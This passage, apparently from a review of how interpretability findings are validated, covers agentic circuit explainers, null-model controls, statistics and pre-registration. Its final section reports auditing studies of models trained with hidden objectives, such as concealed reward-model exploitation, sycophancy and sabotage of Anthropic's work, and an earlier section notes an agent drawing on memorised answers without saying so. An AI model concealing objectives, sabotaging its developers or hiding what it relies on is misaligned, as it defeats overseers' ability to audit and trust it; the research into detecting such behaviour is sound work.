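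The researchers tested the agent on six published circuit analyses, in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA 7B. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component, and its descriptions often matched the experts'. But by this measure, designing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage over a single-pass baseline. In the baseline, Claude received a fixed set of results from ten prompts and wrote its description in one step, much as language models label latents.

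Claude had memorised the published findings on at least one circuit. When the researchers asked about the Mary and John circuit without providing experimental results, Claude listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled some of the findings. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it did not mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms and still made mistakes. One of the few clues was a single-pass description of head 9.9 that used the original paper's term "name mover".

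Claude could also guess the expected answer. On another task, keeping track of which object is in which box, Claude did not acknowledge knowing the published circuit, but it proposed an algorithm similar to the one in the paper without running any experiments. Few behaviours have well-studied circuits, and these few have a limited number of plausible explanations.

To test whether the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results for the Mary and John task with shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then fell sharply. If Claude had relied only on memory, accuracy should not have fallen even when all the results were shuffled. The steady accuracy with less shuffling is harder to interpret, because Claude may have used its memory or still seen the pattern in the data.

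### When the published label is doubtful

Matching the experts is also a poor test if the experts were wrong, because an agent could lose marks for a more accurate answer. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia 160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label might still suit the prompts in the original study, but it is doubtful as a general description. In the box task, several heads also did not consistently behave as the published analysis described.

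As an alternative, the researchers proposed a score that uses no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what information it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two swaps:

distance = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

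JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the rest of its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

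The researchers averaged this score over all heads in five of the circuits:

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, mean | Single pass, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

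Both automated systems beat random groups on every task, and the experts usually did better still. The experts' near-zero score for coloured objects suggests that their groups for that task are not very distinct. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones on four of the five tasks, but there was practically no relationship on the Pythia task.

This score does not depend on human judgement, but a memorised grouping would still score as well as one based on experiments. It also tests only the groups, not their descriptions, so two interchangeable heads could share a wrong description. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

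### A benchmark with less to remember

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) takes a different approach to leaked answers. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The correct role of each of the 163 components therefore follows from the program rather than from an expert's reading of the experiments. The benchmark leaves out the two versions of the Mary and John task because an agent might remember the answer. This reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't eliminate it, because the models come from an existing benchmark.

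The HyVE agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another. It receives the list of five possible role tags only after it has finished investigating. Two language models scored the written descriptions, and the lower score counted.

| Model running the agent | Correct role tag | Description quality | Correct account of the task | Code that ran |
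|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores look less impressive when compared with simple guessing. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 components of the other type, MLPs. The tag counts are consistent with every attention component being an "aggregator" (32) or a "router" (11), and with "mapper" (72) being the most common tag for MLPs. If so, labeling every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right for 104 of 163 components, or 64 percent. Qwen barely beats that score, while the other three models do clearly better.

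The account of the overall task has a similar weakness, because HyVE receives examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and a capable model might work out from those alone that a network counts or sorts. The descriptions of individual components are harder to guess, and no model scored above 0.59 on them. The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted the observations, and most of their failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that didn't run.

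Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. It described eight of the ten components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got six right and three partly right with GPT-5.4. Llama 3 8B is more realistic than the small transformers, but the researchers acknowledge that memorisation remains a concern for naturally trained circuits like this one.

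## Findings that passed the same controls

Some findings have passed controls like those in the earlier cases. Passing is stronger evidence when the finding could easily have failed. A null model that differs from the real system in many ways is easy to beat, and a language model may rate a label as correct even when it fits loosely. A few studies used harder tests, such as comparing the findings with annotations that experts had made for another purpose, or judging the results by a rule that the researchers had set before running the control.

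### Effects that training ignores

Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer transformer with a randomised one and found that latents from the trained network got clearly higher interpretation scores. But that gap closed in the larger models that Heap and colleagues tested.

Bricken and colleagues also used a check that a randomised network would be less likely to pass. They wanted a latent's effects on the model's output to agree with the interpretation they had drawn from the text that activated it. Autoencoder training doesn't use these effects, so the researchers could treat them as independent evidence. They also wanted the interpretation to hold on varied text, including examples written to test it. When they ablated the Arabic latent, the effects agreed with their interpretation.

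The researchers also worried that some dictionary-learning methods, which search repeatedly for the best combination of directions, might recover patterns that the model itself cannot access. They chose an encoder similar in design to the model's own layer, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In a one-layer model, a latent also acts on the output almost directly, so its effect is easier to check than in a deeper model, where later layers can change or cancel it.

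### Annotations from biologists

In board games, researchers can check what a latent represents without relying on anyone's interpretation of examples, because the position determines whether a white knight is on a given square. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites work that matched latents to labelled positions in chess and Othello. In a comparison on chess games, trained transformers clearly outperformed random ones. Such a test covers only concepts defined in advance, so a latent that matches none of them might still represent something else about the game.

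Simon and Zou used a similar standard for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids much as BERT predicts hidden words. Simon and Zou trained dictionaries of 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of a small protein language model, ESM-2. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records where proteins have binding sites, structural domains and other known features.

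A latent counted as a match if its F1 score for some concept exceeded 0.5 on each of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Precision was the share of activating amino acids that had the annotation. Recall was the share of annotated domains in which the latent was active at least once. This definition of recall is lenient, but it accommodates latents that activate on only a small part of a domain. For example, one latent activates on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 when computed over amino acids and 1 when computed over domains.

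Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept. When the researchers shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and trained new dictionaries, none of the new latents matched a concept. The shuffled model is a good null model because the proteins, the annotations and the number of comparisons (about 4.4 million latent-concept pairs per layer) stay the same, so if chance could produce matches, some should have appeared there too. The shuffled model did yield hundreds of latents for individual amino acids, which resemble the single-word latents that Heap and colleagues found.

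The researchers chose the best of 20 training settings for each layer of the real model, but the best of only six for the shuffled one. That gave the real model more chances, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between zero and thousands. Their comparison with single neurons is less impressive when the counts are converted to shares. At most 46 of a layer's 320 neurons matched a concept, which is 14 percent, compared with 25 percent of latents.

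A latent can match an annotation without the model using it, so Simon and Zou used steering to test for use in the case of one simple pattern. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three latents respond to that repetition. Increasing their activation at a single glycine made another glycine more likely three positions later. Increasing the activation of three other latents, which respond to glycine in general, affected only the steered position, so the effect three positions later is hard to attribute to steering in general.

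In another case, a latent for a short pattern called the Nudix box activated strongly on a protein that Swiss-Prot had not annotated with the pattern. A second database, InterPro, lists the pattern for that protein. This example was hand-picked, but it shows that an apparent false positive can be a missing annotation in the reference database.

### The same arrangement in another model

If dictionaries capture something that language models generally learn, latents from different models should be arranged in similar ways. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired each latent in one model with the latent in another whose activity correlated with it most on the same text. It then compared the two sets of directions using a measure called SVCCA, which finds the linear combinations of each set that correlate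 best with each other and averages those correlations. A score of 1 means that the main directions of one set map perfectly onto those of the other.

The similarity score between the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. Random pairing keeps both sets of directions and removes only the correspondence between them. It also measures how much similarity a small sample produces by chance. In one comparison, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.15 with random pairing, while 228 latents for time scored 0.05.

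Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, latents for emotions scored 0.60, against 0.12 for random pairing. Latents for countries did not pass, because the difference between their score of 0.39 and the 0.17 for random pairing was not statistically significant.

The score of 0.70 covers only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, after noticing that these lowered the scores, and kept only pairs that shared a top-activating token. These filters typically left about 20 percent of pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, although random pairing gave less than 0.001.

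Similar arrangements might also come from the text rather than from what the models learned. To test this, the researchers compared dictionaries for Pythia 70M with dictionaries for a copy whose weights were random except for the token embeddings, and found very low similarity.

This control is weaker than it seems, because the dictionaries were poor. The researchers trained them on 100 million tokens, about 1 percent of the number used for the public dictionaries for the same model. Two sets of dictionaries for the *trained* model, started from different seeds, had an average similarity of only 0.376 in matching layers. When the researchers compared one of these sets with the public one, two of the six layers showed almost no similarity. A low score can therefore result from a badly trained dictionary as well as from random weights. Repeating the comparison with better dictionaries would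 show how much of the difference is due to the weights.

### Rules written before the control

If researchers see the result of a control before deciding what it would mean, they can often find an interpretation that saves their claim. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* by writing down in advance which results would change their conclusions.

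Their task was to find an entry's counterpart in another formal system, such as the same theorem written for two different proof-checking programs. They ran each entry through Gemma 2 9B and averaged the strengths of 131,072 latents over its tokens. They then multiplied each latent's strength by a weight for rarity:

weight = log(N / (1 + n))

N is the number of entries and n is the number that activate the latent. With 1,000 entries, a latent active on nine of them has a weight of log 100 ≈ 4.6, and one active on all of them has a weight of zero because the researchers replace negative values with zero. The candidate with the most similar weighted strengths is the predicted match. The main measure is an average score, where a counterpart ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores 1/2, one ranked third scores 1/3, and so on.

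The null model was a dictionary with random directions, the same number of latents and about the same average number active. Yang and colleagues decided that the claim in their title would stand if the learned dictionary was significantly better on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random one was within the margin of error on at least eight, they would credit the rarity weights instead. The learned dictionary won 16 of 17 comparisons and tied on the other. It also won all three comparisons on biomedical terms, which the researchers added later. These are some of the scores:

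| Task | Learned, weighted | Random, weighted | Learned, unweighted | Random, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean to Metamath | 0.661 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.156 |
| Theorems, Lean to HOL Light | 0.898 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.484 |
| Terms, Chinese to English | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.482 |
| Programs, seven languages | 0.464 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.429 |

Without the weights, the random dictionary did better on two of these four tasks. A researcher who tried only the unweighted version might have concluded that learning the directions added little. One reason is that a few latents are active on almost everything. Without weights, a latent labelled "mathematical or programming notation" was among the five largest contributors to 99 percent of correct matches.

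The count of 16 wins in 17 comparisons overstates the independent evidence, because seven of the comparisons come from one collection of computer programs. In four of those seven, the learned dictionary's advantage was 0.016 or less.

The researchers had calculated the rarity weights from the same entries they were matching. Under another of their rules, they would report this as a limitation if using a separate library lowered a score by more than 0.05. The Metamath score fell from 0.661 to 0.588, so they reported it.

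The outcome of a third rule is less certain. Yang and colleagues claim that simpler corrections to the ordinary activations do not work as well as their method. They would have dropped this claim if any one correction had come within the margin of error on at least eight of 16 comparisons, and they report that none did. But their significance test appears to mix two measures for the seven programming languages. It uses scores of 0.98 to 0.99 for their method, which scores between 0.40 and 0.49 elsewhere in the paper. With those lower scores, one correction, which removes the 36 most prominent directions from the activations, beats their method on five languages. It also comes within the margin of error on two other tasks. That makes seven comparisons, one short of the eight needed to drop the claim, and Python would be an eighth if its near tie, 0.483 against 0.485, is within the margin of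 error.

This problem does not affect the comparison with random directions, but the random dictionary was not a perfect match for the real one. Its average number of active latents was close (123 against 128), but its median was only 50, and 11 percent of its latents were never active in the sample used to set it up. It was also entirely random, so the study does not show whether the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues would have done just as well. The study also does not test whether the latents' names are right, because the matching never uses them.

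### Thirty selected latents against thirty random ones

Researchers can also test contrastive selection by replacing the selected latents with random ones. Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They studied disordered regions, stretches of protein with no fixed shape, which help determine where in a cell a protein gathers. They trained a language model on 54 million such regions and a dictionary of 16,384 latents on its activations.

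For each of six cell compartments, the researchers selected the 30 latents most over-represented in proteins found there. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for writing sequences that activated those latents. A separate program, ProtGPS, scored the new sequences from 0 to 1 on how strongly it associated them with the compartment. The extra training might have raised the scores regardless of which latents were used, so the researchers repeated it with three random sets of 30 latents for each compartment. As another control, they shuffled the amino acids in the sequences written for the selected latents.

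| Compartment | Before extra training | Random latents | Selected latents | Selected, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Chromosome | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear speckle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Stress granule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear pore complex | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Selection clearly beat random choice for the nucleolus, a structure inside the nucleus, but clearly not for P-bodies, which are clusters of RNA and protein outside the nucleus. The three random runs for P-bodies averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Since scores cannot be negative, one run must have scored about 0.7 and the other two close to zero. If the researchers had drawn only the high-scoring random set, it would have looked like a discovery.

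The stress granule result passed the random-latent control but failed the shuffling control. The selected latents scored 0.32 and the random ones 0.05, but shuffling the sequences raised the score to 0.68, so that score depends more on the mix of amino acids than on their order. For the nucleolus, shuffling halved the score, so order matters there.

The random sets were also harder to activate. Sequences for the nucleolus activated 99 percent of the selected latents but only 59 percent of the random ones, so part of the gap may reflect how well the training worked. This can't explain the failure for P-bodies, where the figures were 69 and 61 percent. A likelier reason is that many of the selected P-body latents were also common in other compartments. When Liu and colleagues used 30 latents not on the other compartments' lists, the P-body score rose to 0.32, still about the same as the random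 average.

ProtGPS's training data included the full-length versions of the proteins that the researchers used to select the latents, so it is not a fully independent check. The researchers therefore also used DeepLoc, a program that predicts broader locations. It gave the nucleolus sequences a 0.90 probability of being in the nucleus, up from 0.43 before the extra training. They report no DeepLoc scores for the random sets, so this check does not show that selecting the latents caused the increase. They have not tested any of the sequences in a laboratory.

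## Standards for accepting an interpretation

Yang and colleagues set their own rules for what a control would mean, while other researchers have proposed rules for interpretability in general. One of the most detailed proposals is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper that Maxime Méloux and colleagues released in December 2025 and later revised. It treats an explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data, like an opinion poll result. An explanation should therefore come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with null models.

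### Four kinds of failure

The paper's demonstration uses BERT with random weights. The researchers found chance correlations with sentiment, and they also found that a simple probe on the network's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing. Unlike the correlations, the probe's success is probably not due to chance, since the activations still reflect the input words, but it doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

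The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error**: the result depends on the seed, the sample of text or the settings, or it comes from many tests without a correction.
- **Poor fit**: even the best explanation of the chosen form describes the network badly. A list of single directions would fit badly if a concept needs several dimensions.
- **Non-identifiability**: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, as with the many probes that have a perfect CCS loss.
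- **Mismatch**: the researchers measured something other than what they claim. The BERT probe measures whether sentiment can be read from the activations, not whether the network works it out.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest problem. It asks researchers to do the following:

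1. State which behaviour they are explaining, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure fit.
2. Report how much error remains in the best explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If it doesn't, they should report the whole set that fits.
4. Report how much the result varies across seeds, datasets and choices of analysis.
5. Compare the result with suitable null models.
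6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternatives remain open.

These steps would not stop anyone from choosing a task that favours their preferred explanation. They would only make the choice visible to readers.

### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formal definition of identifiability. Let q be a question about the network, such as "What is the output if this neuron is set to zero?" The error of an explanation e is:

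L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. The result therefore depends on which questions researchers ask as well as on the network.

A tiny network from the paper shows how this works. The input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Three candidate explanations are that A does the work, that B does, or that both do:

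| Experiment | Network's output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "Both" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary inputs can't distinguish the three explanations. Choosing the simplest doesn't help either, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple and both are incomplete. Forcing each neuron to 1 does distinguish them, but in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will do so.

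Even a small network can have many candidate interpretations. In an earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

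The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 when each hidden layer had two neurons to 910,000 when each had five. There was less ambiguity when a network had to learn up to four logic gates at once, so a language model, which learns many tasks, may be less ambiguous than these small networks. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

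*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with causal abstraction, a stricter standard that relies on interventions. Researchers propose an algorithm, run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To decide what to copy, they first train an alignment map, which translates the activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these to each step of the algorithm.

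Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task can perfectly match any algorithm for it if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. However, the researchers also trained such maps on the Mary and John task, and the maps reached 100 percent accuracy on new examples with randomly initialised Pythia models. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

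The linear maps are more informative because they can fail. Their success still depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which the experiment does not test. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, and argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind causal claims.

Explanations that fit the same data can also differ in what they predict elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model that might represent gender directly or use a person's profession as a stand-in. Both interpretations are reproducible, and only testing the model on text unlike the original data can show which is right. A developer would need to know this before trying to fix the model.

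Even if a network implements one particular algorithm, as a realist might argue, researchers would still need evidence that singles it out. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, in which several explanations can be acceptable if each makes good predictions or helps someone control the network.

### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models and asks researchers to report which one they used, because each answers a different question:

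| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Does the result require any training? |
| Random layers, trained token vectors | What the input vectors already contain | Do the trained layers add anything? |
| One re-randomised block | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on these particular directions? |
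| Shuffled labels | The activations, but not their link to the concept | Could the method fit arbitrary labels this well? |
| Early checkpoint | The architecture and some of the training | Did the pattern appear along with the ability it should explain? |

A badly chosen null model can make a test meaningless. Rotating activations is useful for testing a claim about single neurons, but a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations would do as well as before, whether or not its original result meant anything. Re-randomising one block gives the later layers unfamiliar input, so a result may disappear because the model is damaged more generally.

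The paper applied two of these null models to probes. For sentiment, it compared each layer of trained BERT with 100 fully random copies, using 1,000 sentences. Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the input vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

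A third test kept Pythia 160M's trained token vectors and randomised the layers above them. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38 percent by the end of the network, and the final trained layers did clearly better than the final random ones. So the trained layers add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

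### Why 20 random copies can be enough

To turn such a comparison into a p-value, researchers run the whole analysis on B null models and count how many do at least as well as the real network:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1)

If B is 20 and no null model matches or beats the real network, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. If the real network were no different from the 20 random ones, each of the 21 would be equally likely to come first, so the real network would have a 1 in 21 chance of doing so. If one null model ties with or beats the real network, p rises to 2/21 ≈ 0.095 and the result fails.

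Twenty copies are enough for a single test planned in advance. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 239 copies, because the correction divides the p-value limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. Testing thousands of latents this way would require far more.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. Of six published circuits, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met all three criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

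### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A researcher who screens a whole dictionary may accept some mistakes if they are a small share of the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share, q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m

The procedure then accepts the first k results. If five latents have p-values of 0.004, 0.025, 0.035, 0.30 and 0.62, and q is 0.1, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure accepts the first three. A Bonferroni correction with the same overall limit of 0.1 would accept only the first, because it compares every p-value with 0.02.

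The standard guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Latents overlap, so this may not be true. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a method called knockoffs, which allows for correlations. For each latent, a computer generates a fake copy that correlates with the other latents as the original does but has no link of its own to the concept. A classifier then receives all the originals and copies together. With βⱼ as the weight it gives to latent j and β̃ⱼ as the weight it gives to the copy, the latent's score is:

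Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A latent with no real link to the concept is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive scores are false. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which:

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar tested latents from one layer of Pythia 70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With q set to 0.1, the method selected 129 of 512 latents as related to sentiment. At most 11 latents can have scored lower than their copies by at least the threshold amount, since (1 + 11)/129 ≈ 0.093 and a twelfth would push the ratio above 0.1.

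The study concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and the rest don't. The method doesn't support the claim about the rest, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. It also tests whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so two good sentiment latents with nearly the same activity could both fail. The 512 were the most active of 32,768 latents, so the result doesn't cover the other 98 percent. The selected latents had scores 5.4 times as large as the others, but some gap was inevitable because they were selected by that score.

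The guarantee also depends on the copies being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them as if latents followed a bell-shaped distribution, but latents are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5 percent of inputs. The 10 percent limit is therefore approximate.

Controlling false discoveries also does not show that a latent affects the model. In the Turkish example from Guo and colleagues, 39 latents passed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but ablating the first one on the list had hardly any effect.

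### Passing the null model is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures this gap on a larger scale. It first shows that an empty explanation can pass a reasonable-looking test. One test of a simplified physical model checks whether it can predict its own future. A model that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The same model failed on all 129 when it also had to preserve measurements the researchers had specified in advance.

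The researchers trained dictionaries on two layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. They labeled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the label only if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This test rejected all 16 null latents, which included random directions and scrambled latents.

To test whether the accepted labels predicted effects, the researchers took the 150 latents with the strongest associations from each layer. For the 405 that they could test properly, they ablated each latent on new text and checked whether the model got worse specifically at predicting the labelled token. This happened for 45 percent of the latents, compared with 0.5 percent of control latents with similar activity. The association was informative, but more than half of the labels failed the test.

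Some of those failures may come from the test itself. The researchers checked the test with directions that should certainly affect a given token. It detected 90 percent of these directions on Pythia 160M. On Pythia 410M, the directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's reliability there is unknown. When the researchers activated latents where they were normally inactive, the test supported 65 percent of the labels instead of 45 percent. The labels were single tokens, and an abstract label such as "deception" would be harder to test.

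### Predictions in advance and blind labelling

Pre-registration means publishing a prediction and its pass mark before looking at the data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies small transformers, argues that researchers cannot quietly weaken a claim after it fails if it has a fixed numerical pass mark. It credits three of its most useful findings to failures that researchers could have disputed under a vaguer standard.

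*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a network keeps during training, includes a public ledger of every registered prediction. The researchers marked each one as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counted an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure. They had also named results that would refute whole groups of predictions. Seven of these results were applicable, and two of the seven occurred.

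*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which concerns experiments on agents' behaviour, argues that pre-registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nobody sees the versions that didn't work. Some researchers doubt that it is useful for such experiments. The paper also discusses a more serious objection, that researchers could explore widely and then register only the analysis that succeeded. One protection against this is to test on data that nobody has examined. *Natural Ungrokking* describes training networks from three extra seeds and setting them aside for later predictions without evaluating them.

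Annotators can also label blind, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did, not knowing which sentences were random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that several people write labels independently and that researchers report how well they agree. It also recommends asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a subject-matter expert.

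Readers also need to know how large the search was. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of molecular structure, is a good example. The researchers sampled 150 latents, and 141 passed an initial screen. A latent counted as interpretable if a judge could pick the one unrelated example out of five at least half the time, when guessing would succeed a fifth of the time. The paper reports that a weaker standard would have accepted 61 of the 141. It also describes an earlier design that compared stable latents with unstable ones and found no difference.

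### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers who train a behaviour into a model know what an investigation should find. In the best-known test, from 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models while concealing that it did so. Three of the four teams found the objective.

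A human team can take the test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that can repeat the test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

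| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that starts the target's replies in many ways | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, though they did help with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it, but some tools that don't use the model's internals did even better. For a model that cheats on coding tests, the autoencoder showed latents for the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent never followed it up. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because it made the models report faults they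 didn't have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things.

Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and the success rate does not measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models as controls. A human auditor had two hours to examine five versions of Claude and was not told that three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor used reports and transcripts from an automated agent and classified all five correctly. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

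Coin flips would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, so the score alone is modest evidence. The transcripts in which the models openly plan or carry out sabotage are much more convincing. However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide, and the audit examined their behaviour rather than their activations. The audit is a good example of a blind test with controls, but it provides no evidence about interpretability tools.

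Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the way researchers train a behaviour into a model strongly affects how readable it is in the model's internals. More realistic training often made it harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check that a model with a planted behaviour has kept its general abilities as well as acquired the behaviour. It reports that most earlier studies it reviewed had not measured whether the model's activations still looked natural.

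A tool's failure on planted behaviours is more informative than its success. *Pando* (2026) makes the same argument about its benchmark, which trains models to follow known decision rules about ten named fields. Researchers know exactly which fields matter, and the paper argues that a tool that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to solve harder, real cases.

### An invented example: a latent for deception

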